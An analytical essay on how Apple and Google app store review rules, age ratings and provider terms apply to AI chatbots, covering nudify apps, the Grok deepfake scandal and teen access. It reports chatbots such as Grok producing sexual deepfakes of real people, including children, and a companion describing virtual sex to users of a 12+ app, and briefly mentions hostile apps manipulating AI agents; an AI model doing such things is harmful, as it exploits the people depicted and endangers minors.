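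Google's next policy announcement, on October 29, 2026, left this gap open. *Policy Deadlines* lists four changes announced that day. Two restrict access to the local network and to the user's contacts. Another requires companies that sell subscriptions with continuing discounts, such as student plans, to disclose who qualifies, how they check eligibility, and what the price will be afterwards. Chatbot providers that offer student plans have until January 27, 2027, to comply.

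The fourth change concerns AppFunctions, which let Android apps offer actions that an AI agent can carry out, such as creating a calendar entry. From April 14, 2027, developers may not use them to deceive or manipulate AI agents, bypass security controls or interfere with other apps. This rule protects a chatbot acting on the user's behalf from hostile apps, but doesn't cover how the chatbot treats the user.

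### What a reviewer receives

Developers submit apps, updates, app bundles, in-app purchases and in-app events for review, according to Apple's *App Review*. If a chatbot requires a login, the developer must supply a working demo account and keep the chatbot's servers running during the review. If legal or security obligations rule out a demo account, Apple may approve a demo mode instead, but it must show all the app's features. The developer also uses notes to the reviewer to explain anything that is not obvious. Since October, apps that need regulatory approval must be submitted with documents proving they have it, according to ConductAtlas.

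A reviewer can then open the app and talk to the chatbot. Apple's guidelines do not require the developer to submit any record of how the model behaved in testing, so the review depends heavily on what the reviewer asks.

In Google's August 2026 guidance, Aquino goes further, telling developers of generative AI apps to give reviewers test accounts that open every AI feature, including paid and country-restricted ones. Developers should also keep records of the safety prompts and edge cases they tested, such as proof that the underlying model refuses requests for explicit image edits or deepfakes. Google does not require these records with every submission, but producing them when asked may speed up review. Thorough reviews and appeals for generative AI apps can take longer than usual.

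Aquino also advises developers to add their own checks on inputs and outputs instead of relying on the model's built-in safety filters, and to test the app with disguised requests, such as uploading a photograph and asking for a beach scene in which the clothes have vanished.

This guidance is useful for an image generator but has two limits for a chatbot. The developer supplies the records and chooses which tests to run and which results to keep. The post also covers only sexual images of real people, so Google asks for no comparable evidence on how a companion chatbot answers a user who talks about suicide, or whether it flirts with a user who has said she is thirteen.

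Even an honest developer can accidentally restrict what reviewers see. *Rejected twice under Guideline 5.6*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes the rejection of a personal finance app for features that seemed "intentionally hidden during the review process". The developer found two possible causes: a banner whose text came from a server, and low usage limits in the demo mode that reviewers used. The developer fixed and disclosed both, but received an identical rejection letter. Chatbot replies commonly come from a server too, and free accounts often have message limits, so a provider would do well to give reviewers an account without limits.

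### Changes that no reviewer sees

Apple and Google approve one version of an app, but a provider can change its chatbot without submitting another. Consider the invented general chatbot again, this time without its romantic persona:

1. On March 1 the provider submits version 4.0. Hidden instructions tell the model to decline romantic role-play. The reviewer asks the chatbot to act as a girlfriend, it declines, and Apple approves the app.
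2. On March 20 the provider switches to a newer, warmer model. The instructions stay the same, but in long conversations the new model sometimes drifts into flirtation.
3. On April 10 the provider adds a romantic persona by changing the instructions on its server.

Every user still has version 4.0. The provider has submitted nothing since March 1, so no reviewer has had a reason to look again.

An older Apple rule, 2.5.2, forbids apps from downloading code that introduces or changes features. It does not seem to help here, because the phone downloads only text. The app displays whatever reply the server sends, as it did during review.

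If a chatbot starts giving dangerous answers about medicines, the same arrangement lets its provider correct the instructions or go back to the old model within hours. Requiring approval for each change would delay repairs too, and large providers probably adjust their systems too often for reviewers to keep up.

A dishonest developer can submit an app that already hides its real content from reviewers. Tsai quotes a Wired investigation of the fake-nude apps that prompted Apple's October changes, which were disguised as language tutors and workout coaches. Each newly installed copy sent a server the user's location, language and a unique identifier, among other information. The server's response determined whether the app displayed its innocent or explicit version. One trigger for the explicit version appears to have been arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms, which a reviewer testing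 a submitted app would have no reason to do.

Reviewers can also miss unsafe behavior when the developer hides nothing and never changes the chatbot. Models usually vary their replies, so the same question may get a refusal in one session and an answer in the next. Some chatbots also remember earlier conversations. A companion that seems harmless in a reviewer's first twenty minutes may behave differently after three months of intimate messages, which the reviewer could discover only by using it for that long.

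### Repeated testing and rule 2.5.19

Aquino writes that safety "isn't just a one-time check" for generative AI, and that Google repeatedly tests apps for controls against nonconsensual intimate imagery for as long as they are in the store. Google has reviewed thousands of apps this way. Outside organizations that specialize in such imagery also report apps to Google through a program for priority flaggers.

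Repeated testing suits a product that keeps changing, and it could catch the chatbot in the example after either change. How much it catches in practice is unclear, because Aquino gives no figure for how often Google retests the same app or how many violations it finds. Sensor Tower counts more than 200,000 apps that mention AI. That count isn't limited to generative apps on Google Play, but it suggests that testing "thousands" may leave many untested.

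A chatbot's server can recognize a test account that the developer supplied and treat it differently from other accounts. To detect this, testers would need to install apps as ordinary users do, from different countries and sometimes through advertisements. Aquino does not specify which accounts Google uses for its later tests.

Testing also works better for some harms than for others. Testers can ask an app to undress someone in a photograph and see within a minute whether it does, but a test that short would miss emotional dependence, which develops over weeks and may not involve any single reply that breaks a rule.

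Apple moved its ban on hidden features from rule 2.3.1 to rule 2.5.19, which explicitly bars developers from misrepresenting an app in review and then changing it, for example by adding functionality that the submitted version lacked. The penalty is removal of the app and expulsion from the developer program.

In the example, the romantic persona added on April 10 closely fits Apple's description. The change of model on March 20 does not, because the provider added no feature and misrepresented nothing. Yet a fifteen-year-old might have a similar conversation after either change. Because Rule 2.5.19 is aimed at deception, it may not cover changes that make a chatbot worse for children without deceiving Apple.

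Tsai, a Mac developer, doubts that the rule will do much even against deception. Apple acknowledged in its announcement that the guidelines already prohibited such apps, and Tsai argues that App Review can only police bait-and-switch after the fact. Apple points to its enforcement record last year, when it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and terminated more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Those figures do not show how many bad apps got through. The Tech Transparency Project examined apps of this kind in *Dangerous by Design*, but neither Apple nor Google answered its questions about how the apps had passed review.

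Expulsion is a serious threat to a company with a known name and one good app, but a much weaker one to the network that Wired investigated, which had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week. If Apple closes one account, such a group can presumably keep publishing through another.

Apple has also made this threat to developers who may not deserve it. In January 2026 it told the maker of PhotoMagic, an AI photo editor, that it might terminate the company's account for trying "to evade the review process". The company wrote in a forum post, *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, that an internal audit had found risky user-uploaded templates, with themes such as kissing and hugging. Shoemaker describes a similar letter to another AI photo app developer, which cited no app, version, date or screenshot. According to Shoemaker, a separate fraud team used to handle these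 terminations, but since about mid-2026 App Review has issued them itself, with no apparent oversight.

These accounts come from developers and a critic, and Apple may have evidence that it did not share with them. Still, they give an honest chatbot provider reason to be careful. The provider can describe significant server changes in the notes for its next submission, keep dated records of its safety tests, and submit an update before switching on a new persona. These steps don't guarantee approval, but they would make it much harder to support an accusation that the provider hid something.

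### Which risks the rules cover

The stores' rules fit specialized apps better than general ones. Apple accepts a drug dosage calculator only from an approved body, such as a manufacturer, hospital or pharmacy, or with clearance from a medicines regulator. A general chatbot can answer the same dosage questions, but the rule does not clearly apply to it. Apple also expects medical apps to remind users to check with a doctor, but a chatbot that people ask about their symptoms is not necessarily a medical app.

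Google explicitly prohibits content that encourages self-harm, while Apple relies on a general power to reject apps that risk physical harm and a rule against urging users into dangerous activities. A chatbot could comply with the wording of both stores' rules and still respond badly to a suicidal user, for example by changing the subject or offering sympathy without mentioning a crisis line.

| Risk | Apple | Google Play | What the rules leave out |
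|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.1.4 bans explicit material; 1.2 requires apps to prevent nonconsensual intimate imagery | Bans sexual deepfakes and apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying" | On Google Play, any express duty to block minors from romantic companions |
| Self-harm | 1.4 allows Apple to reject apps that risk physical harm | Bans content that encourages self-harm | How a chatbot should respond to a user in crisis |
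| Emotional dependence | No specific rule | No specific rule | The entire risk, including designs that discourage users from leaving |
| Dangerous advice | 1.4.1 and 1.4.2 cover medical apps and dosage calculators; 1.4.5 covers urging users into risky activities | Bans content that encourages dangerous activities | Honest mistakes by a general chatbot |
| Data sharing | 5.1.2(i) requires permission before personal data goes to third-party AI | General user-data requirements; the AI policy adds none | Most of what a provider may learn from chats with its own model |

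## Removing apps that do harm: "nudify" apps and Grok

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude or sexual images. Apple and Google both ban these apps, and outside researchers have repeatedly checked whether the companies enforce the ban. The results are probably the best public evidence of how the stores enforce any rule on AI, because a tester can quickly see whether an app breaks this one. They are also relevant to chatbots, because the most notorious source of such images in January 2026 was Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI.

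Some of the victims are schoolchildren. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, in which 6% of young people said someone had targeted them with AI-generated intimate images.

### Three rounds of tests

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group critical of large technology companies, published three investigations in 2026. In each, its researchers searched the stores, installed apps that came up and uploaded pictures of AI-generated women. They tried to make each app undress the woman or put her face on a naked body. In the first two investigations, they used only free features. If an app had none, they sometimes judged it by the sexual templates on its home screen.

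The group's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* counted the apps. Its *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* examined search results and advertising, and its *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) tested what a thirteen-year-old could download.

| | January 27 | April 15 | October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps tested | Top results for obvious terms, plus a list from CNBC | Top 10 results for each of 7 terms | Top 15 results for each of 14 terms |
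| Apps that failed | 47 on the App Store, 55 on Google Play | 18 of 46 on the App Store, 20 of 49 on Google Play | 135 across both stores |
| Downloads of the apps found | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue of the apps found | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removals afterwards | 28 by Apple, 31 by Google | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google | Some by each company |

The January figures cover 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores. Apple and Google each removed more than half of the apps listed for its store, and Apple warned other developers that their apps could also be removed.

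The market almost certainly did not grow as much as the revenue estimates, which rose more than thirtyfold between April and October. In October the researchers added ordinary search terms such as "AI photo editor", which probably brought in large mainstream apps that most people use for other things. The estimates, from the analytics firm AppMagic, cover all of an app's downloads and revenue, however people use it. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) mistakenly treats the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's own revenue, but the apps earned that money and the stores keep only a commission.

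The counts also use a broad definition. In January the researchers included apps that would go no further than putting a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing, and so did the October count, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). The choice is defensible because Google Play's policy bans sexually suggestive poses in minimal clothing, but some developers dispute it. One face-swap company told the Tech Transparency Project that Google had investigated its app after the January report and found it fully compliant.

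A study of nude images alone found an even higher failure rate. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps by hand and got 109 of them to produce nonconsensual nudes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. Another 16 refused some attempts but not all. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that nobody had designed the underlying AI models to avoid this use, and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. Many of these apps may therefore be carelessly made rather than disguised nudify apps, and a reviewer could catch them by trying the obvious misuse.

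### Ratings, search results and advertisements

In April the Tech Transparency Project found 31 nudify apps rated as suitable for minors. One video generator from the January report was rated 9+ on the App Store and 13+ on Google Play. Google replied that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play. That is technically true, but Google can remove an app if its developer answered the coalition's questionnaire falsely.

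For the October report, the researchers set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for a fictional thirteen-year-old boy. On one account with each company, they turned on parental controls, which limited him to apps with suitable ratings and required a parent to approve every download. Neither company had suggested these controls when the researchers created the accounts.

Even with the controls on, the Apple account could get 24 of the apps and the Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. A parent asked to approve one of them would have seen it labelled suitable for a thirteen-year-old. The stores later removed some of the apps, but the copies already on the test phones kept working.

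The stores also helped people find such apps. In April, an ad for a nudify app was the top result in three of the seven App Store searches. Apple sells and places all the ads in its store. Google Play showed a carousel of dozens of sponsored apps, many blatantly pornographic. Both stores suggested search terms as the researchers typed, and these suggestions led to nine more nudify apps on the App Store and two more on Google Play.

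By October, both companies were blocking the most explicit searches, at least for the teenage accounts. But the boy could still find the apps by searching for neutral terms, and both stores showed him advertisements for some of them. Blocking search terms is quick, but it doesn't keep users from finding an app that its developer describes as a photo editor.

The researchers also found companion chatbots. Two of them, Kindroid and Talkie, let the researchers upload a photograph of a woman and refused to show her topless, but then put her in a bikini. Kindroid said its filter had worked as designed, because swimwear is not sexual content. A user can therefore build a companion from a photograph of a classmate, and the store's rules on sexual images address only part of that problem.

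### Grok in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 xAI added animated companion characters to the Grok app. The best known was Ani, an anime-style young woman who flirted with users and could appear in lingerie. The newsletter Platformer reported that the App Store rated the app 12+ at the time. Apple's questionnaire had no specific question about romantic companions until November 2026. The question added then would call for an 18+ rating.

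Grok is available as its own app and inside X, Musk's social network. In the larger scandal, X users were publicly asking it by early January 2026 to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. EPIC, an American privacy group, cites an estimate of three million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, about 23,000 of them depicting children.

On January 9 three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok, as MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) reported. According to Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, they argued that leaving the apps up would undermine the companies' claim, in public and in court, that their stores are safer than direct downloads. They also noted that both companies had moved quickly against apps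 for lawfully reporting immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

X first limited image generation to paying users. Wyden replied that the change only made some users "pay for the privilege of producing horrific images", according to PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X*. X then said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Neither Apple nor Google removed the X or Grok app.

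Apple said little in public, but in April NBC News obtained a letter in which Apple told the senators what it had done. It had found both X and Grok in violation of its guidelines, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. When the developers submitted new versions, Apple judged that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and warned that it might remove the app, as quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Apple approved a second Grok submission after further changes, The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reported.

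xAI's changes are harder to establish. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a confusing series of moderation changes, some of them easy to get around. The best outside check is the Tech Transparency Project's spring tests, in which Grok's iPhone and Android apps both refused to undress women in uploaded pictures. The group therefore left Grok out of its count, even though Grok was the first result in several of its searches.

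Removing Grok would not have stopped other apps from producing sexual images with xAI's technology. In the same tests, a small chatbot app on the App Store, from a developer in Tokyo, sent its image requests to xAI and produced a topless picture. The developer told the Tech Transparency Project that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", tightened the settings and raised the app's rating from 16+ to 18+. Apple had pressed xAI to fix one app, but other developers, whose filters might be weaker, could still use xAI's technology.

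Grok's legal troubles continued after Apple approved the update. Sherman notes that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026 over sexualized images on Grok.

### San Francisco's demand and the new store rules

On May 19, 2026, a coalition of 55 civil society organizations called on state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google for hosting nudify apps, according to EPIC (2026).

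San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, acted first, sending Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters on July 16 about 13 apps, eight on the App Store and five on Google Play. Most of them advertised face swapping. TechSpot reported that Chiu accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" an illegal trade in deepfake pornography by carrying the apps, handling the payments and keeping a share. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026), which dates the letters July 17, reports that the companies had 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with their developers.

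The accusation is more about payments than moderation. A store can say it missed one bad app among many, but that excuse is weaker if it processed the app's subscription payments every month.

Apple replied the same day that it had removed three of the eight apps, was terminating their developers' accounts and had told the developers of four others to fix violations or face removal, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. Apple did not explain in its statement what happened to the eighth app. The headline's "ordered" is too strong, since a cease-and-desist letter is a demand and no court had ruled on it.

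Google published its guidance for developers of generative AI apps on August 25, 40 days after the letters and about 12 days after the deadline. Aquino described repeated testing and wrote that when Google suspends or removes an app for such imagery, it also blocks the app from advertising and earning money across its platforms. San Francisco had asked for something close to this, but Aquino presents it as part of Google's existing defenses and does not mention the city.

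Apple revised its guidelines on October 16, according to AiSeek's *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines* (2026), an automated news summary. The revision came nine months after the senators' first letter, three months after San Francisco's letters, and three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple to comment on its October findings. The group highlights the three-day gap, but a company could hardly draft and approve new rules that fast, so the inquiry may have affected the timing of the announcement more than its content. The longer run of reports, letters and press coverage is a more likely cause, although Apple has not said so.

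Apple already banned nudify apps, so the value of the new wording depends on enforcement, which was soon tested. Apple had removed 19 more apps by November 2, after Wired investigated the network of disguised apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Sherman, who directs campaigns at the feminist advocacy group UltraViolet, calls the guideline change "the floor, not the ceiling" and says the network includes more than 400 apps.

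### What enforcement totals cannot show

Apple answers such criticism with its overall record for 2025, when it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and terminated more than 193,000 developer accounts. A store without any review would presumably be much worse, but these totals don't show what share of harmful apps Apple caught.

If Apple's reviewers stopped 150,000 unsafe apps and missed 1,500, they would have caught 99% of them. If they had missed 150,000 instead, they would have caught only half, but Apple would still report the same total. A rise in that total from one year to the next could mean either better reviewing or more unsafe submissions.

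Apple's "safety issues" category covers far more than AI, and Apple does not say how many of the 150,000 apps were "nudify" apps or chatbots.

*Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), sent by Senator Ossoff of Georgia on April 1, requests several of the missing figures. It asks how many nudify apps Apple had found through its own processes, how many user reports it had received in the past year, what it had done in each case and how many employees worked on the problem. The first number matters most. If Apple finds nearly all such apps itself, the cases in the press are rare exceptions, but if it mostly relies on outsiders to report them, the true number could be much higher than anyone has counted.

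The public cases suggest that the stores rely on outsiders to find these apps. When 404 Media investigated such apps in 2024, Apple removed three, but only after the reporters had sent it links to them. The removals in January, April, July and November 2026 also followed lists or findings from outside. These cases are weak evidence of how many apps the stores catch themselves, because apps that Apple quietly rejects don't get news coverage, and Apple says it has proactively rejected many. Still, the outside researchers found their examples with a store's own search box and free features, which Apple and Google could have used just as easily.

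In November, Senator Ron Wyden and the two other senators who had written about Grok questioned the companies' ability to identify repeat offenders, break up coordinated networks and monitor apps after approval. Apple's totals don't measure that ability. It would be more useful to know how long a harmful app stayed in the store, how many people installed it before its removal and how often the same developers returned under another name.

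### Whether the threat of removal works

Developers can fix a harmful app quickly once someone has identified it. In January, the Tech Transparency Project asked a Polish company about its dress-up app. The company released an Android update with stronger filters and reported the fix in its reply on January 23, four days before the project's report came out. By the spring, two other apps that had produced nude videos or face swaps would produce nothing more revealing than bikinis. Grok's apps were also refusing to undress people within about three months of the scandal. The suits from Virginia and Oregon were filed about ten months after the scandal, and a final judgment could take years.

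It is uncertain how much of Grok's improvement was due to Apple. In the same weeks, the British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations, and Indonesia became the first country to block the chatbot. Any of these could have prompted xAI to act. Apple's distinctive contribution was to examine a particular fix, find it inadequate and hold up the update until xAI improved it. A court could order something similar, but could not have done so as early as January.

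Critics can accept all this and still object to how Apple used its power. The apps stayed available while Grok was generating the images, and the public learned of the warning three months later, from a letter that a news organization obtained. A private warning may get quicker cooperation from a company that would fight a public one. But because Apple kept this warning private, other chatbot providers did not learn what standard they had to meet, and parents who had Grok on a child's phone did not know that Apple had found it in violation.

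It is less clear that Apple treats large firms more gently. Apple removed three obscure apps on San Francisco's list and closed their developers' accounts, while Grok kept its listing after producing images on a far greater scale. But Apple first warned four of the other apps on that list, as it did Grok and several developers in January, so it seems to give second chances fairly often. There is also a reasonable argument for sparing an app with many legitimate uses when its provider can fix the harmful one, and X and Grok fit that description better than an app built to undress people.

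The developer's size probably still matters. Apple risks little by removing a small face-swap app, but removing X would have angered millions of users and a company that was already suing Apple under antitrust law. It would also have left X's website and every installed copy of the app running. The threat of removal is therefore most credible against the developers who can do the least harm, although the senators' example of the immigration apps suggests that the stores also consider who requests a removal.

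For chatbots, the more serious limitation is that app stores depend on outsiders for evidence of harm. A reporter can send Apple a list of nudify apps with a screenshot for each, but someone who suspects that a companion chatbot is making teenagers dependent, or handling suicidal users badly, has no such quick proof. If stores mostly remove apps after outsiders bring them evidence, they are least likely to remove apps for these harms.

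## Comparing store rules with the provider's own terms

The minimum age in a provider's terms need not match the store's label, and ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each combine the two differently:

| Chatbot | App Store rating | Google Play rating | Minimum age in the terms | Rule for minors | Age check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13+ (June 2026) | Not confirmed | 13 (2023 terms) | Parent's permission under 18 (2023 terms); restricted version for ages 13 to 17 (since August 2026) | Birth date, plus a prediction from account activity |
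| Claude | 18+ (March 2026) | Teen (June 2026) | 18 | Excluded | The store's age information, in certain US states |
| Grok | 16+ (June 2026) | Teen (May 2026) | 13 | Parent's permission from 13 to 17 | Self-reported birth date |

Protect Young Eyes, a group that reviews apps for parents, lists the same ratings for Claude and Grok in its *Claude App Review* and *Grok App Review*.

Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* gives 18 as the minimum age for all users. xAI's *Terms of Service* set the minimum at 13, or higher if the user's country requires it. Users aged 13 to 17 need permission from a parent, who must also agree to the terms. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gives the same ages in *Grok*. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) also set a minimum of 13 and required a parent's permission for users under 18. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT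 for Teens, a stricter version of its chatbot, and said it would try to enroll all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*).

Providers differ even more in how they check age than in the age limits they set. OpenAI may treat an account as a teenager's regardless of the birth date the user gave, and it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure. xAI asks Grok users only for a birth date and does not enforce its rule on parental permission, according to Common Sense Media.

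### Why the numbers differ

An app's age rating describes its content, while the minimum age in a provider's terms is based on contract law, children's privacy law and the provider's own view of risk.

In many legal systems a minor can back out of a contract, which gives providers a reason to ask for a parent's agreement. The minimum age of 13 comes largely from privacy law. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13. In the European Union, each country sets its own age of consent to data processing, between 13 and 16, which helps explain why xAI's terms defer to national minimums. Neither law requires a general chatbot to exclude everyone under 18, so Anthropic apparently chose its higher minimum itself.

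Apple's App Store lists ChatGPT as 13+ and Claude as 18+, although both developers declare their sensitive content as infrequent. In the *ChatGPT* listing, OpenAI declares seven kinds, including realistic violence and sexual content. In the *Claude by Anthropic* listing, Anthropic declares six. None of Anthropic's declarations requires an 18+ rating, as frequent sexual content would, so Claude's rating almost certainly comes from Apple's rule that developers must raise the rating if their own terms set a higher minimum age.

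A parent cannot tell from an app's store page why its developer raised the age rating. Apple displays the new rating but leaves the content descriptions unchanged, so Claude's 18+ label appears beside a list of content that seldom appears in the app. Developers could explain the reason on a web page about age suitability, but Apple doesn't require them to link to one.

Grok's 16+ label does come from content, because its App Store listing declares frequent mature or suggestive themes. ChatGPT's listing omits that category, which is broad enough to include war and real-world crimes, subjects people surely discuss with ChatGPT. If OpenAI had also answered "frequent", ChatGPT would be rated 16+ too. Some of the gap between the two labels may reflect how each company interpreted the form.

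### A rating below the minimum age

Google Play's *Claude by Anthropic* listing, updated on June 12, 2026, rates the app Teen, for ages 13 and up. If parents limit a fifteen-year-old's Android phone to Teen apps, the teenager can install Claude, although Anthropic's terms exclude anyone under 18. A 13+ limit on an iPhone would block the app.

Anthropic blocks some of these users after they download the app. New laws in certain US states require stores to verify ages and share the result with developers. The Claude app uses this information to stop people under 18 from creating an account or signing in. Anthropic is introducing the restriction state by state, and where it does not yet apply, neither Google's label nor the parents' settings will keep the teenager from installing Claude and breaking its terms.

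The family bears most of the consequences. The parents believed they had allowed a suitable app, and the teenager may lose the account and everything in it. A garbled review on Claude's App Store page seems to describe such a loss. The reviewer complains that Anthropic deleted one account because the user was a child, mentions a 13+ label, and laments losing months of work and saved chats across several banned accounts. Nobody can verify the story, but enforcing the terms would cause the same kind of loss for any teenager who relied on the app.

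A teenager who gets past an adults-only rule may also have less protection than one the provider allows. Protect Young Eyes found no parental controls in Claude, which makes sense for a product meant for adults but gives parents no controls to use if their child uses it anyway. OpenAI, by contrast, accepts teenagers and tries to give them a safer version.

A store may also wrongly list an adult as a minor. In that case, Anthropic cannot correct the record and refers the user to Apple or Google. The wrong age may date from years earlier, when a parent set up the account as part of a family group.

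Smaller gaps of this kind used to be common because Apple had no 13+ label. The next label above 12+ was 17+, so a provider with a minimum age of 13 had to choose a label that was either one year too low or four years too high. In March 2025, ChatGPT's App Store page showed a rating of 12+, one year below the minimum age in OpenAI's 2023 terms. Apple added a 13+ label later that year.

### A rating above the minimum age

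Grok's App Store age rating has risen above xAI's own minimum age of 13. The app was rated 12+ when xAI added its animated companions in July 2025. By January 2026 it was rated 13+, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which judged Grok's overall risk "unacceptable". By June it was rated 16+.

xAI's terms allow a fourteen-year-old to use Grok if their parents have agreed to the terms. The teenager can install the app on an Android phone limited to Teen apps, because Grok is labeled Teen on Google Play, but not on an iPhone limited to 13+ apps. Neither store's rating applies to Grok's website.

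Because of this mismatch, xAI loses some young users, and parents who want their child to have Grok have to change their settings. Other parents probably benefit from the higher label, since Grok's App Store page advertises Valentine, "a romantic male with poetic charm", and Ani, who "blushes and sends hearts as your bond grows". The low minimum age is more worrying than the high label, because xAI accepts thirteen-year-olds based on a birth date and a permission that it does not check.

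When xAI answers Apple's new question about romantic companions, the gap between Apple's age rating and the minimum age in xAI's terms will probably widen to five years, since the terms could still admit users at 13.

Apple's Ask to Buy does not satisfy the permission rule either. A parent who taps "approve" allows a download, but xAI's terms require the parent to agree to a contract with xAI, which the parent may never have seen.

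### Whether the two have to agree

Apple makes developers raise an app's age rating if it is below their own minimum age for users, but it does not make them raise a minimum age that is below the rating. This is one of the easier store rules to enforce, because a reviewer only has to compare two published numbers, without talking to the chatbot.

Google's guide to ratings contains no equivalent instruction. Claude is rated Teen on Google Play, which suggests that a developer can leave its store rating there five years below the minimum age in its own terms.

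No general law appears to require an app's store age rating to match the minimum age in the provider's terms. Under the US state laws that Anthropic mentions, the provider learns how old the user is and can apply its own minimum regardless of the rating. A store's age check does not necessarily relieve the provider of its duties. Help Net Security notes that in countries where Apple confirms that users are adults before they download 18+ apps, developers may still have to confirm this separately under local law.

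An app's store rating can match its provider's minimum age and still be a limited guide to what young users will see. ChatGPT is rated 13+ and has accepted users from 13, but what a thirteen-year-old sees depends on OpenAI's controls. Apple notes on the app's page that some content may be rated higher but that the developer manages access to it.

Those controls became stricter in August. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT for Teens tightens limits on explicit sexual material and on content about self-harm, violence, eating disorders and dangerous activities. Parents with linked accounts receive alerts in a few high-risk situations but cannot read the conversations. Elgan argues that the launch shows OpenAI could protect adults in the same way but chooses not to.

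Seven weeks after the launch, Common Sense Media reported that the promised guardrails were not working as described, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. If so, parents who relied on the match between the store's age rating and the provider's minimum age were depending on guardrails whose effectiveness neither number measures.

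### Content for adults that the stores forbid

A provider may want to offer adults something that a store bans at every age rating. OpenAI came close to doing so with an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the plan in October 2025, promising "erotica" for verified adults, and OpenAI planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot.

OpenAI delayed the launch twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the decision to pushback from staff, investors and advisors. TechSpot reports that OpenAI confirmed the hold, saying it was shifting its focus to other products. The company also wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android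 Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September 2026 the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions the app stores, but the stores' rules would have complicated any launch. Apple bans explicit descriptions of sexual activity even in apps rated 18+, so verifying that users were adults would not have helped. OpenAI could have kept the writing milder, but if such content became frequent, Apple's form would have raised the whole app's rating from 13+ to 18+. OpenAI would then have had trouble offering teenagers a special version of ChatGPT, because they might not have been able to install the app on their phones.

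Google's ban on AI apps meant mainly for sexual gratification would not have covered ChatGPT, but Google's broader restrictions on sexual content might have applied to what the mode produced.

Offering the mode only on ChatGPT's website would have avoided some of these problems, but a user's chat history syncs to the iPhone app. An erotic story that an adult wrote with ChatGPT on a laptop might have appeared in the app unless OpenAI filtered old conversations as well as new ones.

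The Grok app in Apple's store could produce sexual descriptions that Apple banned. In July 2025 the journalist Casey Newton tested Ani, a companion character in the app, and found it "more than willing to describe virtual sex with the user", as quoted by 9to5Mac. The app was rated 12+ at the time.

If the provider resolves this mismatch by obeying the store, adults get a more limited product on their phones than on the web, and the provider may lose subscriptions. If it doesn't obey, the mismatch harms children whose parents trusted the label, at least until the store acts.

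### Conduct that neither document covers

9to5Mac also argued that a higher age rating would do nothing about young, emotionally vulnerable users becoming attached to Ani. Terms of use do little about this either, because they mostly regulate the user's behavior, not the chatbot's. A provider can add its own limits, as OpenAI did when it barred ChatGPT for Teens from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. But that limit applies to one product for one age group, and companies that sell companionship have little commercial reason to copy it.

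In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined how such companies design their apps. They listed more than 130 companion products, kept the Android apps that focus on simulated relationships and let users customize a character, and chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

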